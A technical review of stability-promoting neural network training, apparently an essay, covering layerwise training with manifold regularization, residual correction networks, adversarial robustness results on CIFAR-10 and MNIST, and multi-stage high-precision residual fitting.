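The proof uses Markov's inequality to get from an average to a limit. Under this inequality, a non-negative random quantity with mean μ exceeds μ/ξ with probability at most ξ. The quantity here is the squared difference between the outputs for two inputs drawn at random from a cluster. The definition requires all pairs to meet the limit at once, but the inequality shows only that a randomly drawn pair meets it with probability at least 1 − ξ.

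Suppose a trained network outputs 0 for 99% of a cluster and 10 for the remaining 1%. Two random inputs from the cluster get different outputs with a probability of 1.98%, and the squared difference between those outputs is 100, so the mean squared difference over all pairs is 1.98. With ξ = 0.05, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 39.6 that at least 95% of random pairs must meet, and just over 98% do. But every pair with different outputs violates the limit, and an attacker would look for those pairs.

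Bounding the difference between every pair of outputs requires more information. If the network is L-Lipschitz and every ball of radius r around an input in the cluster contains at least a share q of the cluster's probability, then no two outputs can differ by more than 2Lr + √μ/q. If two outputs differed by more, enough neighbouring pairs would also differ by a large amount to push the mean above μ. With many input dimensions, q is usually tiny unless r is large, so the bound is usually too large to be useful.

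The step from the training inputs to the whole cluster also has a problem. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a function chosen independently of the sample, but this network was trained to have a small penalty on those same inputs. An overfitted layer could map all the training inputs close together and still scatter new ones. With unlimited data and bounded weights, as in Corollary 3.11, this problem disappears, but the one with Markov's inequality remains.

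The assumption of a unique minimiser is needed for continuity, but it conflicts with the other assumptions. At γ = γmax, the weights W = −I give a penalty of zero with b = 0, but also with any positive b, since the output is always b, so the minimiser is not unique. At lower values of γ, two quite different sets of weights can tie for the minimum, and the trained function may jump from one to the other as γ passes that value.

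Still, a weaker result survives without this assumption. Take one layer with fixed inputs and let D stand for all the terms in its loss other than γΦ. Suppose the weights that minimise the loss at γ₁ give D₁ and Φ₁, and those that minimise it at a larger γ₂ give D₂ and Φ₂. Each choice is at least as good as the other at its own γ:

D₁ + γ₁Φ₁ ≤ D₂ + γ₁Φ₂ and D₂ + γ₂Φ₂ ≤ D₁ + γ₂Φ₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives Φ₂ ≤ Φ₁, and the first then gives D₁ ≤ D₂. A larger penalty weight therefore never increases the spread within the training clusters and never improves the rest of the loss. Without a sparsity or physics term, the rest of the loss is the error on the training data, so any gain in accuracy from this kind of stability must be on new inputs.

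A small spread in the hidden features does not ensure similar predictions, because the penalty leaves out the output layer. If a hidden layer shrinks all its features tenfold, Φ falls by a factor of 100, but the output layer can restore every prediction exactly by multiplying its weights by ten. The limit in Corollary 3.11 contains a constant that depends on the output layer's weights and can grow as γ grows. Whether the predictions become more stable therefore has to be measured.

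### Why new layers stop learning

A new layer can learn by gradient descent only if the loss has a non-zero slope at the layer's starting point. Proposition 3.15 gives two necessary conditions for this. The activation function must have a non-zero slope at zero, and the weight of the stability or physics penalty must differ from the one used for the previous layer.

The second condition follows from the zero start. When the previous layer finished training, the pull of the data error on its features exactly balanced the pull of the penalty. The new layer passes on the same features, so if the weights are unchanged, the two pulls still balance and nothing moves. If γ changes from γᵢ to γᵢ₊₁ and there is no physics term, the slope is proportional to

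(γᵢ − γᵢ₊₁) × (slope of Φ).

Corollary 3.16 applies this to a penalty weight that shrinks by a constant factor. In the house-price run, the weight started at 0.06 and halved with each new layer, so the difference was 0.03 for the first added layer and 0.015 for the second. For a tenth added layer, it would have been below 0.0001. The slope tends to zero and training saturates, meaning that further layers barely reduce the loss.

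The argument assumes that the previous layer is at a minimum of the loss for each training example separately, whereas ordinary training at best reaches a minimum of the summed loss. This is a very strong assumption for a network with a single numerical output. The gradient of the data error with respect to an example's features is proportional to its prediction error times the output weights. Under the assumption, this gradient must balance the penalty's gradient for every example. If the penalty's gradient goes to zero, the prediction errors must too, unless the output weights vanish. A network that met the assumption throughout would therefore fit its training data almost perfectly.

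If the pulls cancel only in total, a new layer may still have a non-zero slope, because it combines the examples in different proportions. Even if the slope is zero, adding the layer can still reduce the loss. Krishnanunni, Bui-Thanh and Dawson (2025), in *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation*, deliberately use activation functions for which a new layer's slope at zero is always zero. They then examine the curvature of the loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is negative, the loss curves downwards in some direction, and a small enough step in that direction reduces it. They therefore start the new layer slightly off zero in that direction, and insert it at the depth where the curvature predicts the largest reduction. If there is no negative eigenvalue at any depth, they add no layer.

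### Saturation is not why stable predictions can be wrong

Promoting stability does not guarantee correct outputs, because stability limits only the differences between a network's outputs. Adding 50 to every prediction of a stable regressor leaves those differences unchanged, so the regressor stays just as stable. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh write that the guarantee is missing "since training saturates for certain hyperparameter settings". Saturation may well explain why their procedure leaves some error behind, but the guarantee would be missing even if training never saturated.

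The two explanations suggest different remedies. If saturation were the whole problem, a schedule that kept new layers trainable would make stable networks correct. One such schedule increases γ from layer to layer, but this also moves the network towards the constant function. Fitting the targets does reduce the error, and the method's second stage fits them by training small additional networks on the remaining error.

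### House prices and heat flow

For the Boston house prices, each hidden layer had 100 units and trained for 50 passes through the data. The training loss fell to 24.2 and then hardly changed. If this loss is the mean squared error with prices in thousands of dollars, the usual unit for this data set, the typical error is about $4,900. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh attribute the plateau to the saturation described in Corollary 3.16. But under the corollary's assumption, the training error would fall towards zero, so the corollary cannot fully account for a loss of 24.2. Freezing the earlier layers and training each new one only briefly may also have contributed.

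In repeated runs with different penalty weights, the validation loss was lowest at an intermediate weight, γ = 0.06, and considerably higher with no penalty (γ = 0). A moderate amount of stability therefore improved predictions for houses outside the training data, probably by limiting overfitting. Finding the best weight required the correct prices of the validation houses.

The heat-flow experiment tested stability more directly. A plate conducts heat better in some places than in others, and the network must infer this pattern from temperature readings at ten points. It returns 12 numbers that describe the pattern. Such problems are difficult because quite different patterns can produce similar readings. By the lower limit derived earlier, a stable regressor must then be wrong about some of those patterns.

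The 20 or 50 training examples were too few to form clusters, so Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh made each set of readings its own cluster and filled it with 100 copies, each altered by 1% random noise. Similarity here means closeness to a particular input, as in local robustness. They also doubled γ with every new layer instead of halving it, which satisfies their condition for trainability.

They trained three networks that differed only in the initial γ. To measure stability, they generated 5,000 noisy inputs for each cluster and recorded the largest difference between any two outputs. This difference fell as γ rose in nearly all clusters, so the penalty stabilised the final predictions despite the loophole in the output layer. The largest difference in a sample is a lower bound on the largest possible difference, although they describe it as an approximate upper bound. Random sampling is less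 likely to miss the worst case with ten input dimensions than with images, but an adversarial attack would have been a stronger test.

The predictions were still rough. With 20 training examples, the relative error was 0.585, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary network of the same size. With 50 examples, the errors were 0.42 and 0.44. The saturation result does not apply to this run because γ doubled from layer to layer, yet the error was still more than 40% of the size of the target quantity. More data reduced the error far more than the stability penalty did. The data error rose slightly during the training of later layers, where γ was large, as one would expect from the inequality D₁ ≤ D₂.

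### A similar penalty under attack

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, had already used manifold regularization to train image classifiers, which they tested with attacks and a verifier. A classifier is robust at an input, in their sense, exactly when it is stable there and classifies the input correctly. They state the same equivalence for numerical outputs, but there a network can be robust without predicting the target exactly. For example, if the target is 20 and a network outputs 20.5 throughout the neighbourhood, every output is within 1 of the target, so the network is robust with a tolerance of 1.

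Comparing training images with each other would provide little information about small changes, because the images are too far apart. Jin and Rinard estimate that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could not cover even 16 dimensions, let alone 3,072. So they create close neighbours. For each image x they pick a random pattern ρ that changes every coordinate by either +ε or −ε, and penalise

‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖².

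A second penalty, called Hamming regularization, discourages ReLU units from switching on or off between x + ρ and x − ρ. The network is a linear function wherever no unit switches. Training does not require an attack, and the large network trained in 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255 under PGD, with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for comparison. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

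| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct predictions that withstand PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 69.95% | 40.54% | 58% |
| Output penalty only | 34.74% | 20.11% | 58% |
| Hamming penalty only | 90.24% | 24.87% | 28% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |

With the output penalty alone, correct predictions are as stable as with both penalties, but there are only half as many. This network scores better than the adversarially trained one in the last column, yet it misclassifies almost two thirds of unaltered images. With the Hamming penalty alone, the network classifies nine in ten unaltered images correctly, but PGD changes most of those predictions.

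Under a stronger attack, an extended version of AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of the network with both penalties fell from 40.54% to 36.90%. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. About 53% of the correct predictions of the network with both penalties stayed correct under attack, compared with about 51% for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network has higher robust accuracy because it classifies more images correctly without an attack.

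Jin and Rinard also trained a network small enough for exact verification. It classified 36.66% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved that its predictions were both correct and stable on 21.04% of all test images. The training penalty alone could not have established this because, as they point out, it makes a function smooth on average, whereas stability concerns the worst case. Proposition 3.9 has the same gap between average and worst case because it uses Markov's inequality.

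## Adding small networks trained on the remaining error

Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh's layerwise training stops improving the network while errors remain. On the Boston house price data, it stopped at a loss of 24.2. In a second stage, they leave the trained network unchanged and train several much smaller networks to predict its errors. Adding these predicted errors to the network's output should bring it closer to the target. But if the corrections differ sharply between similar inputs, the second stage can undo some of the stability produced by the first.

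### How the corrections work

The residual of a training input is its target minus the current prediction. Algorithm 2.2 reduces the residuals as follows:

1. Compute the residual of every training input.
2. Create a shallow network with one or two hidden layers, and set the weights and biases of its output layer to zero.
3. Train this network for a limited number of passes to predict the residuals from the original inputs, and keep the best version.
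4. Subtract its outputs from the residuals. The differences are the targets for the next network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 while the validation loss keeps falling, up to a maximum number of networks.

The final prediction is the sum

f(x) = N(x) + Q₂(x) + Q₃(x) + …,

where N is the first-stage network and the Qs are the corrections. If the last network failed to lower the validation loss, the sum leaves it out.

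A new network's output layer starts with all zeros, so the network initially outputs zero for every input, and adding it changes no prediction. It can still learn, although the first update changes only the output layer, because the hidden layers have no effect on the output while the output weights are zero. From the second update on, all layers can change.

Suppose house A is in the training data and sold for 30 (in thousands of dollars). House B has similar features but is worth only 25, and it is not in the training data. An invented run with two corrections might go like this:

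| Network | Output for A | Sum for A | Residual of A | Output for B | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 24 | 24 | 6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Q₂ | 4 | 28 | 2 | 3.8 | 28.3 |
| Q₃ | 1.5 | 29.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.7 |

The error for house A falls from 6 to 0.5. The error for house B rises from 0.5 to 4.7, because the small networks give it almost the same corrections as house A. If this happened to many houses, the validation loss would rise and the procedure would stop. But the validation loss is an average, so it can fall even when the error for a particular house rises.

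In the first version of the paper, *Layerwise Sparsifying Training and Sequential Learning Strategy for Neural Architecture Adaptation*, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh (2022) used a weaker stopping rule. They kept adding networks as long as the training loss fell by a set fraction, 10% for the house prices. They also wrote that the error at a training input gets smaller with each added network, but training reduces only the average loss. If one correction changes the errors at two inputs from 6 and 1 to 2 and 3, the mean squared error falls from 18.5 to 6.5, but the error at the second input grows.

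For classification, the procedure as described is incomplete. Suppose the first network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The target is 1, 0, 0, so the residual is 0.3, −0.2, −0.1. In the first version, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh name cross-entropy as the loss for classification, but cross-entropy requires targets that are probabilities. With negative targets it has no minimum, because the network can lower it without limit by pushing the probability of the second class towards zero. A squared-error loss on the residuals would avoid this.

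### A definition that includes correctness

Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh call the result they aim for "approximate δ-robustness" (Definition 3.19). Write Q for the sum of all the corrections. The function f = N + Q is approximately δ-robust at an input x if

- N and Q are each δ-stable on the cluster that contains x, meaning that the outputs for any two inputs in the cluster differ by no more than a limit δ;
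- ‖f(x) − c‖ ≤ ι, where c is the correct target and ι is a small tolerance.

The second condition requires f(x) to be correct to within an error of ι. The first condition does not guarantee this, because every constant function meets it. The first version of the definition required f(x) = c exactly. The tolerance is there because a network that reproduces every training target exactly has usually overfitted.

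By the inequality for regressors derived earlier, the error at any other input x′ in the cluster, with target c′, is then at most

ι + δ_N + δ_Q + |c − c′|,

where δ_N and δ_Q are the limits for N and Q. For the house prices this is a weak guarantee, because each of the five clusters contains many houses, whose prices can differ widely.

The definition also sets no maximum for δ. Any continuous function on a closed and bounded cluster is δ-stable for some δ, so the stability condition excludes little without a stated value of δ. Algorithm 2.2 does not use ι. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh remark that enough added networks will bring the residual of a training input below ι, but the algorithm stops when the validation loss stops falling, and many residuals may still be larger than ι at that point.

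### Early stopping as a source of stability

The first stage uses a penalty to keep N stable. The second stage has no such penalty, because the residuals are small and a penalty could keep the added networks from learning anything. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh rely on early stopping instead. Proposition 3.20 bounds how much Q can change within a cluster in terms of the number of training steps.

The proof has three steps. It assumes activation functions that never enlarge a difference between two inputs, such as ReLU.

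1. A layer can enlarge the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The Lipschitz constant of a network with three weight matrices is therefore at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₃‖.
2. Each step of gradient descent changes a matrix by the learning rate ℓ times the gradient. After m steps, the norm of a matrix is at most its initial norm plus ℓ times the sum of the norms of all m gradients.
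3. The output of one correction can therefore vary within a cluster by at most the product of these three limits times the cluster's diameter. The limits of all the corrections add up to a limit for Q.

(The published formula also multiplies the initial weights by ℓ. This is right only if one divides them by ℓ beforehand.)

With no training steps, the output layer is still zero, so the limit is zero and Q adds nothing. As with the stability penalty at its maximum, the network is most stable when it has learned nothing. Further steps can only raise the limit.

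The bound on the Lipschitz constant grows quickly with the number of training steps. Suppose the two hidden matrices start with norm 1 and the output matrix with norm 0, every gradient has norm 1, and the learning rate is 0.001. After 100 steps, the bound is 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.1, or about 0.12. After 1,000 steps it is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and after 10,000 steps it is 11 × 11 × 10 = 1,210. In the larger of the two MNIST experiments, some corrections trained for up to 400 passes. With 48,000 training images in batches of 900, that is 21,600 steps, which gives a bound of about 11,000. Since residuals of class probabilities lie between −1 and 1, a bound this large is of no practical use.

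The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound. If the gradients alternate between two opposite directions, the bound grows with every step even though the weights never move more than 0.001 from their starting point. Multiplying the norms also assumes that each layer stretches most strongly in exactly the direction the previous layer stretched its input. Computing the norms of the trained matrices would take little effort and avoid the first source of looseness.

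The proposition doesn't cover the experiments either, because it assumes plain gradient descent and Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh used Adam. Adam rescales every step so that each weight typically moves by about ℓ, even if the gradient is tiny. A single step that moves every weight by 0.001 in the same direction can change the norm of a 500 by 500 weight matrix by up to 0.5.

In practice, the validation loss determines how long the corrections train. For the house prices, the first two corrections trained for up to 70 passes and the later ones for up to 100, because the residuals become increasingly nonlinear and harder to fit. The networks that correct the most irregular errors therefore have the weakest stability limit.

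Small size alone would not keep the corrections stable, because even a function with one parameter, such as 1,000x, can have a slope of 1,000. In the first version, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh suggested limiting the Lipschitz constant by using networks with few parameters or by training for few passes.

### What a correction costs in stability

When networks are summed, their Lipschitz bounds add up. If N has the Lipschitz constant L_N and the corrections have L₂, L₃ and so on, then

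|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ (L_N + L₂ + L₃ + …) × ‖x − z‖.

If the first network has a constant of 2 and the two corrections have constants of 1.5 and 1, the combined bound is 4.5. Each added network weakens the guarantee.

A correction must be steep to remove a large error at one input without changing the output at a nearby one. Suppose N has an error of e at an input x and is exactly right at another input z, a distance d away. A correction q that removes the error at x and leaves the output at z unchanged must satisfy q(x) = e and q(z) = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is at least e/d. For an error of 6, the constant must be at least 12 if z is at distance 0.5, and at least 60 if z is at distance 0.1.

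If both inputs have residuals, only the difference between them matters. With residuals r_x and r_z and a tolerance of ι at both inputs, the correction needs a slope of at least

(|r_x − r_z| − 2ι)/d.

A constant correction can repair an error that is the same for every input. An error that varies gradually needs a correction with only a gentle slope, but one that differs greatly between similar inputs needs a steep correction.

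Houses A and B, for example, had initial residuals of 6 and 0.5. If the houses are 0.5 apart, correcting both exactly requires a slope of 5.5/0.5 = 11. The two corrections added 5.5 to A and 5.2 to B, a slope of only 0.6. They were very stable, which is why they made the prediction for B so much worse. With a maximum slope of 4, the total correction could differ by at most 2 between the houses, so the best compromise would leave an error of 1.75 for each.

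Early stopping limits each correction separately, but the sum of several corrections can still be steep. For example, three networks with a slope of 4 each can add up to a slope of 12. In the smaller MNIST experiment, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh allowed up to 20 rounds of correction.

A steep correction does not always make the sum steeper. Suppose houses C and D are both worth 30 and lie 0.5 apart, but N predicts 24 for C and 30 for D. From D to C, N falls by 6, so the correction must rise by 6 to make the sum 30 at both houses. The correction removes an instability, although the Lipschitz bound doubles from 12 for N to 24 for the sum. Definition 3.19 does not capture this improvement because it measures the stability of N and Q separately. To match the targets, f needs a slope of zero between C and D and at least 5/0.5 = 10 between A and B, whatever method produces the prediction.

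In classification, a correction can weaken the guarantee for inputs that the network already classified correctly. The cat image discussed earlier had a margin of 1.6, and the class scores had a Lipschitz constant of 20, so its label was safe for changes smaller than 0.04. Suppose corrections with a Lipschitz constant of 10 fix the predictions for some other images and leave the cat's scores unchanged. The guaranteed radius for the cat falls to 1.6/(2 × (20 + 10)), or about 0.027. The label may still be safe at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

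### House prices

Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh compared their two-stage method with three alternatives. The first, the baseline, is a fully connected network of the same depth and width whose layers all train together, with early stopping. They trained it from 100 random starting points and reported the best result. The second, Forward Thinking by Hettinger and colleagues, also trains one layer at a time, but it does not preserve the network's output when it adds a layer. The third is an architecture search that tries random combinations of depth and width up to the size of the layerwise network.

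These are the losses on the Boston test set:

| First network | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Layerwise with stability penalty | 24.2 (training or test loss) | 7.11 |
| Baseline | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Forward Thinking | 28.0 | 11.5 |
| Architecture search | 9.28 | not reported |

The figure of 24.2 appears as the test loss in the first version of the paper and as the training loss in the later one. The loss is the mean squared error, so with prices in thousands of dollars, a loss of 7.11 means a typical error of about $2,700, compared with $3,300 for the baseline and $3,000 for the architecture search.

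Each correction network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, which comes to 151 parameters with the 13 features in this data set. Adding corrections increases the baseline from 82,301 parameters to 82,905, and the difference of 604 corresponds to four such networks. The complete two-stage model has only 48,474 parameters because the sparsity penalty removed many weights in the first stage. At most 11,601 of the model's parameters were trained at the same time.

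The test set is also small, with about 152 houses (30% of 506). A single house with an error of $10,000 adds 100/152, or about 0.66, to the mean squared error. The baseline's improvement from 11.2 to 10.5 is about the effect of one such house, and the gap between 11.2 and 7.11 is about the effect of six. A different random split could change these figures considerably, and the results include no measure of how much they vary between splits.

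### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, the first-stage networks had either 20 or 500 units in each hidden layer. The corrections had two hidden layers of the same width. The test accuracies were:

| Method | 20 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| Layerwise with corrections | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| Baseline | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Baseline with corrections | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Forward Thinking | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| Forward Thinking with corrections | 96.0% | 98.4% |
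| Architecture search | 96.47% | 98.3% |

On 10,000 test images, the two-stage method makes about 90 fewer errors than the baseline with 20 units (a 23% reduction) and about 50 fewer with 500 units (28%). If each network's errors were independent draws, the standard error of the difference in error rate would be about 0.26 percentage points with 20 units and 0.17 with 500. Both gaps are around three standard errors or more, so the choice of test images probably does not explain them. The method's lead over the architecture search at 20 units is less than two standard errors, as is its lead over Forward Thinking with corrections at 500 units.

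This calculation leaves out the differences between training runs. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh first reported 96.3% for the 20-unit baseline, the best of ten random starts, but in the later version they reported 96.0%, the best of 100. More attempts should not produce a lower maximum, so something else in the set-up must have changed. That change shifted the result by a third of the gap the comparison is meant to establish.

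### Why the baselines gained so little

Adding corrections to the baseline lowered the house-price loss by only 0.7 and did not improve results on MNIST. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh attribute this to the baseline lacking the stability they consider necessary for the corrections to succeed. They draw the same conclusion from Forward Thinking.

The house-price results for Forward Thinking contradict this. It has no stability penalty either, and the corrections reduced its loss from 28.0 to 11.5, a drop of 16.5. If 24.2 was the layerwise network's test loss, the corrections lowered it by 17.1, about the same amount. The two networks that gained a lot from the corrections are the two that started with large errors.

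A simpler explanation is that residual networks can learn only from errors on the training data. Suppose a network fits every training target exactly but is off by 3 on new inputs. Its training residuals are all zero, so a residual network learns to output zero, and the error of 3 remains. This is close to what happened on MNIST, where Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh report that Forward Thinking overfitted after its first few layers and left residuals too small to learn from, and that the baseline behaved similarly.

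Early stopping probably explains the rest. The baseline for the house prices trained until its validation loss stopped improving, so its remaining errors were mostly ones that further training had not helped to predict for new houses, such as noise in the prices. The layerwise network was instead held back by its penalties, frozen layers and brief training. These limits can leave regular errors that even ten ReLU units can learn.

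Stability may still have helped. After corrections by the same kind of networks, the layerwise network reached 7.11 and Forward Thinking only 11.5. The first stage must therefore have given the layerwise network a better starting point, perhaps because its stability penalty prevented overfitting. But the two methods also differ in their sparsity penalty and in how they add layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability.

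An experiment in the first version comes closer to doing so. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh trained the baseline with the same stability and sparsity penalties as the layerwise network. The penalties lowered its house-price loss from 11.2 to 10.3. On MNIST, they made no difference with 20 units and raised accuracy from 98.2% to 98.3% with 500. The penalties alone thus account for little of the advantage. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh did not report adding corrections to this penalised baseline, or to a layerwise network trained with γ = 0. If corrections work because of stability, they should help the penalised baseline much more than the ordinary one and fail on the layerwise network without the penalty.

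### Untested stability

Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh measured accuracy after adding the corrections, but not stability. They measured stability only in the heat-flow experiment, where they skipped the second stage because training did not saturate. In the house-price and MNIST experiments, where they did add corrections, they did not report how much the summed output changes between similar inputs or how it responds to an adversarial attack.

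The results therefore show that the complete method can be more accurate than ordinary training on two small data sets, but not whether the corrections preserve the first network's stability. A PGD attack on the MNIST networks before and after the second stage would help to answer this. If clean accuracy rose but the share of correct predictions that withstand the attack fell, the corrections would have made the predictions more accurate but less stable. The example of houses C and D suggests that accuracy and stability could also rise together if the corrections mainly removed false differences between similar inputs.

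Krishnanunni announced in March 2025 that the journal *Computer Methods in Applied Mechanics and Engineering* had accepted the paper. In their later work on topological derivatives, Krishnanunni and colleagues reduce the remaining error by inserting new layers into the network instead of adding separate networks to its output. The method can add layers before the loss stops falling, either on a fixed schedule or when a validation measure indicates that the network needs one. They tested it on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that it can outperform both a fixed baseline and other ways of growing a network. They analyze how an added layer affects training, and distinguish this from research on how changes to the input affect a network's output.

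## Residual fitting for high precision and in boosting

Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh's corrections had to remove errors of several thousand dollars in predicted house prices. *Multi-stage Neural Networks* (Wang and Lai, 2023) applied residual fitting to errors that were already tiny and reduced them nearly to the precision with which a computer stores numbers. Corrections this small pose little risk to stability if they also stay small between the training points.

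### Fitting what one network misses

One of their examples is the function sin(2x + 1) + 0.2e^(1.3x), sampled without noise at 300 points between −1 and 1. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units soon learns the function's shape, but its mean squared error levels off at about 10⁻⁸, which means a typical error of about 10⁻⁴. Adding units, layers or data makes no clear difference.

The remaining error oscillates rapidly. Neural networks learn slow variation first and fast variation late or never, a tendency known as spectral bias. Part of the cause is the usual choice of starting weights. A function of size 1 that oscillates f times per unit of x has slopes of about 2πf, but a new network varies slowly, so its weights must grow a long way before it can follow such a function. Networks also have trouble with targets much smaller or larger than 1. Wang and Lai therefore adapt each new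 network to the residual it has to fit:

1. Train a first network on the data in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the residual at every training point and its root-mean-square size s.
3. Divide the residual by s, so that the new target has a size of about 1.
4. Find the residual's dominant frequency f, the strongest one in its Fourier spectrum.
5. Create a network with sine units in its first layer, and multiply the weights of that layer by a factor proportional to f.
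6. Train it on the rescaled residual, multiply its output by s and add the result to the earlier prediction.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough.

A second stage reduced the loss from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴, which brought the typical error to 10⁻⁷, the limit for 32-bit numbers. The two networks had about 2,400 weights in total, while a single network with 2,700 weights plateaued at a higher loss. With 64-bit numbers, four stages brought the error close to 10⁻¹⁶. According to the fitted convergence curves, a single network would need about ten billion training steps to reach an error of 10⁻¹⁰, while the staged method needs a few hundred thousand.

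The frequency factor must not be too large. When Wang and Lai set it as high as the number of data points, the network matched the training points almost perfectly but was far off between them. Further stages cannot repair this, because the residuals at the training points are already close to zero. To avoid this problem, they recommend about ten data points per oscillation. By the fourth stage, the residual oscillated 150 times per unit of x, which requires at least 2,830 points.

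### How steep the corrections are

A correction a·sin(ωx) has size a and angular frequency ω = 2πf. Its slope is aω·cos(ωx), so it adds at most aω to the slope of the prediction. With ω = 50, a correction of size 0.001 adds at most 0.05, but one of size 0.1 adds up to 5. If the first network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the sum is 2.05 with the smaller correction and 7 with the larger one.

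The size of the correction also limits its effect directly. Its values lie between −a and a, so between two inputs a distance d apart it changes by at most

aωd or 2a, whichever is smaller.

A correction that stays between −0.001 and 0.001 can therefore never change by more than 0.002, even if its frequency is a million and its slope reaches 1,000. If a regressor's output changes by at most δ between similar inputs, it changes by at most δ + 0.002 after the correction. Lipschitz stability, which limits the change in output in proportion to the distance between inputs, would be much weaker because the correction is so steep.

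In Wang and Lai's experiments, the frequency of the residual rose slowly as its size s shrank, roughly in proportion to s^(−1/6). The slope of the residual is proportional to its size times its frequency, which is s × s^(−1/6) = s^(5/6). If the residual becomes a million times smaller, its frequency rises tenfold and its slope falls by a factor of 100,000. Later corrections are therefore much flatter than earlier ones, and the slope of the sum approaches that of the target function. The network becomes as stable as the function it fits, without any stability penalty.

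By the same law, the error in the seventh derivative is proportional to s^(−1/6), so it grows as the fit improves. This can matter when a network has to satisfy an equation that contains such high derivatives, but it hardly affects stability.

### Noisy targets

These results depend on exact data. Suppose every target contains independent noise of size 0.01. Once the network has learned the underlying function, only noise remains in the residual, and step 3 enlarges it to size 1 for the next network to learn. With 300 points between −1 and 1, neighbouring points are about 0.0067 apart and their noise typically differs by 0.014, so fitting the noise exactly takes slopes of about 2. More data makes an exact fit steeper, and with 3,000 points it takes slopes of about 20. The corrections stayed flat on exact data because the residual shrank as its frequency rose, which no longer happens when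 the residual is noise.

Sometimes the network cannot fit such a residual. Al Kadhim and Prosper (2024), in *Modeling Sampling Distributions of Test Statistics with Autograd*, tried the multi-stage method on a problem from particle physics and astronomy. Their network estimated the probability that a statistic computed from event counts is below a given value. Because counts are whole numbers, this probability rises in uneven jumps, and the residual was jagged and changed abruptly with the problem's parameters. They used the sine layer, the rescaled residual and enlarged first-layer weights. A simple network could fit the residual for one parameter setting at a time, but none of the standard networks they tried could fit it for all settings together. Recurrent networks did better, but not well enough for a further stage.

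### More dimensions and the largest error

A single dominant frequency describes a function of one variable fairly well, but in two dimensions waves can also run in different directions. On a simple two-dimensional function, three stages of the original method left an error of about 10⁻⁸. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Network* (Ng, Wang and Lai, 2024) reached 10⁻¹³ with the same number of training steps. It uses a Fourier transform to split the residual into waves and starts each unit in the first layer with the frequency, direction and phase of one of the strongest waves. Training then adjusts these values.

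With four stages, they fitted a 512 × 512 snapshot of a simulated turbulent flow (262,144 values) to about 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the last three networks has 300,000 weights between its first layer and the next alone. With more weights than data, a perfect match on the grid would not guarantee accuracy between the grid points.

The Fourier transform also needs values on a regular grid. Ten points per dimension make 100 values in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2025), in *HiPreNets*, therefore leave out the spectral step and divide each residual by its largest absolute value. They trained a network to predict the state of a power grid five seconds ahead from 20 numbers, the speeds and angles of ten generators. One correction network had these effects on validation data:

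| | Typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, before | 0.00413 | 0.277 |
| Speed, after | 0.00167 | 0.180 |
| Angle, before | 0.00565 | 0.124 |
| Angle, after | 0.00148 | 0.053 |

The correction reduced both the largest and the typical errors, but it reduced the typical errors proportionally more. The largest speed error was 67 times the typical one before the correction and 108 times afterwards. The worst errors occurred in the first few seconds of each simulation, before the grid settled. When Mulle and colleagues trained the correction with two million extra examples from this period, the largest speed error halved to 0.089.

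After the division, every residual lies between −1 and 1. If the new network fits the residuals with an error below some q < 1 everywhere, the largest remaining error falls to at most q times its previous value. A network that always outputs zero has q = 1, so it leaves the largest error unchanged. But training usually minimises the mean squared error, and a network can lower that while making a few predictions worse. For a formula that describes the refraction of light, wider networks cut the typical error from 0.00008 to 0.00003, while the largest error rose from 0.0065 to 0.0121. *Multigrade Neural Network Approximation* (2026) proves that some choice of weights makes the largest residual converge to zero as the network grows. The proof constructs these weights but does not show that training would find them.

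Mulle and colleagues also tried to remove the largest error with a small "patch" network that acts only near it. Without a limit on its output, the patch made corrections orders of magnitude too large on inputs that differed only slightly from its training inputs. They solved this by capping its output at the largest error in the validation data. For one formula with two inputs, the patch then cut the largest validation error by 93%, but the largest error on fresh test data by only 11%. In the same region, the test data contained an error nine times as large as any in the validation data, even though the validation data had a million points in only two dimensions.

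### Equations instead of data

Much of the later work on multi-stage training concerns physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation instead of matching known outputs. Their "residual" is how much the output violates the equation. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for solutions of fluid equations in which some quantities become infinite. Multi-stage training reduced the violation from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³ for two solutions of a one-dimensional model, which is precise enough for a computer-assisted proof. One solution is stable and the other is unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the initial flow leads away from it. This instability is a property of the flow, not of the network.

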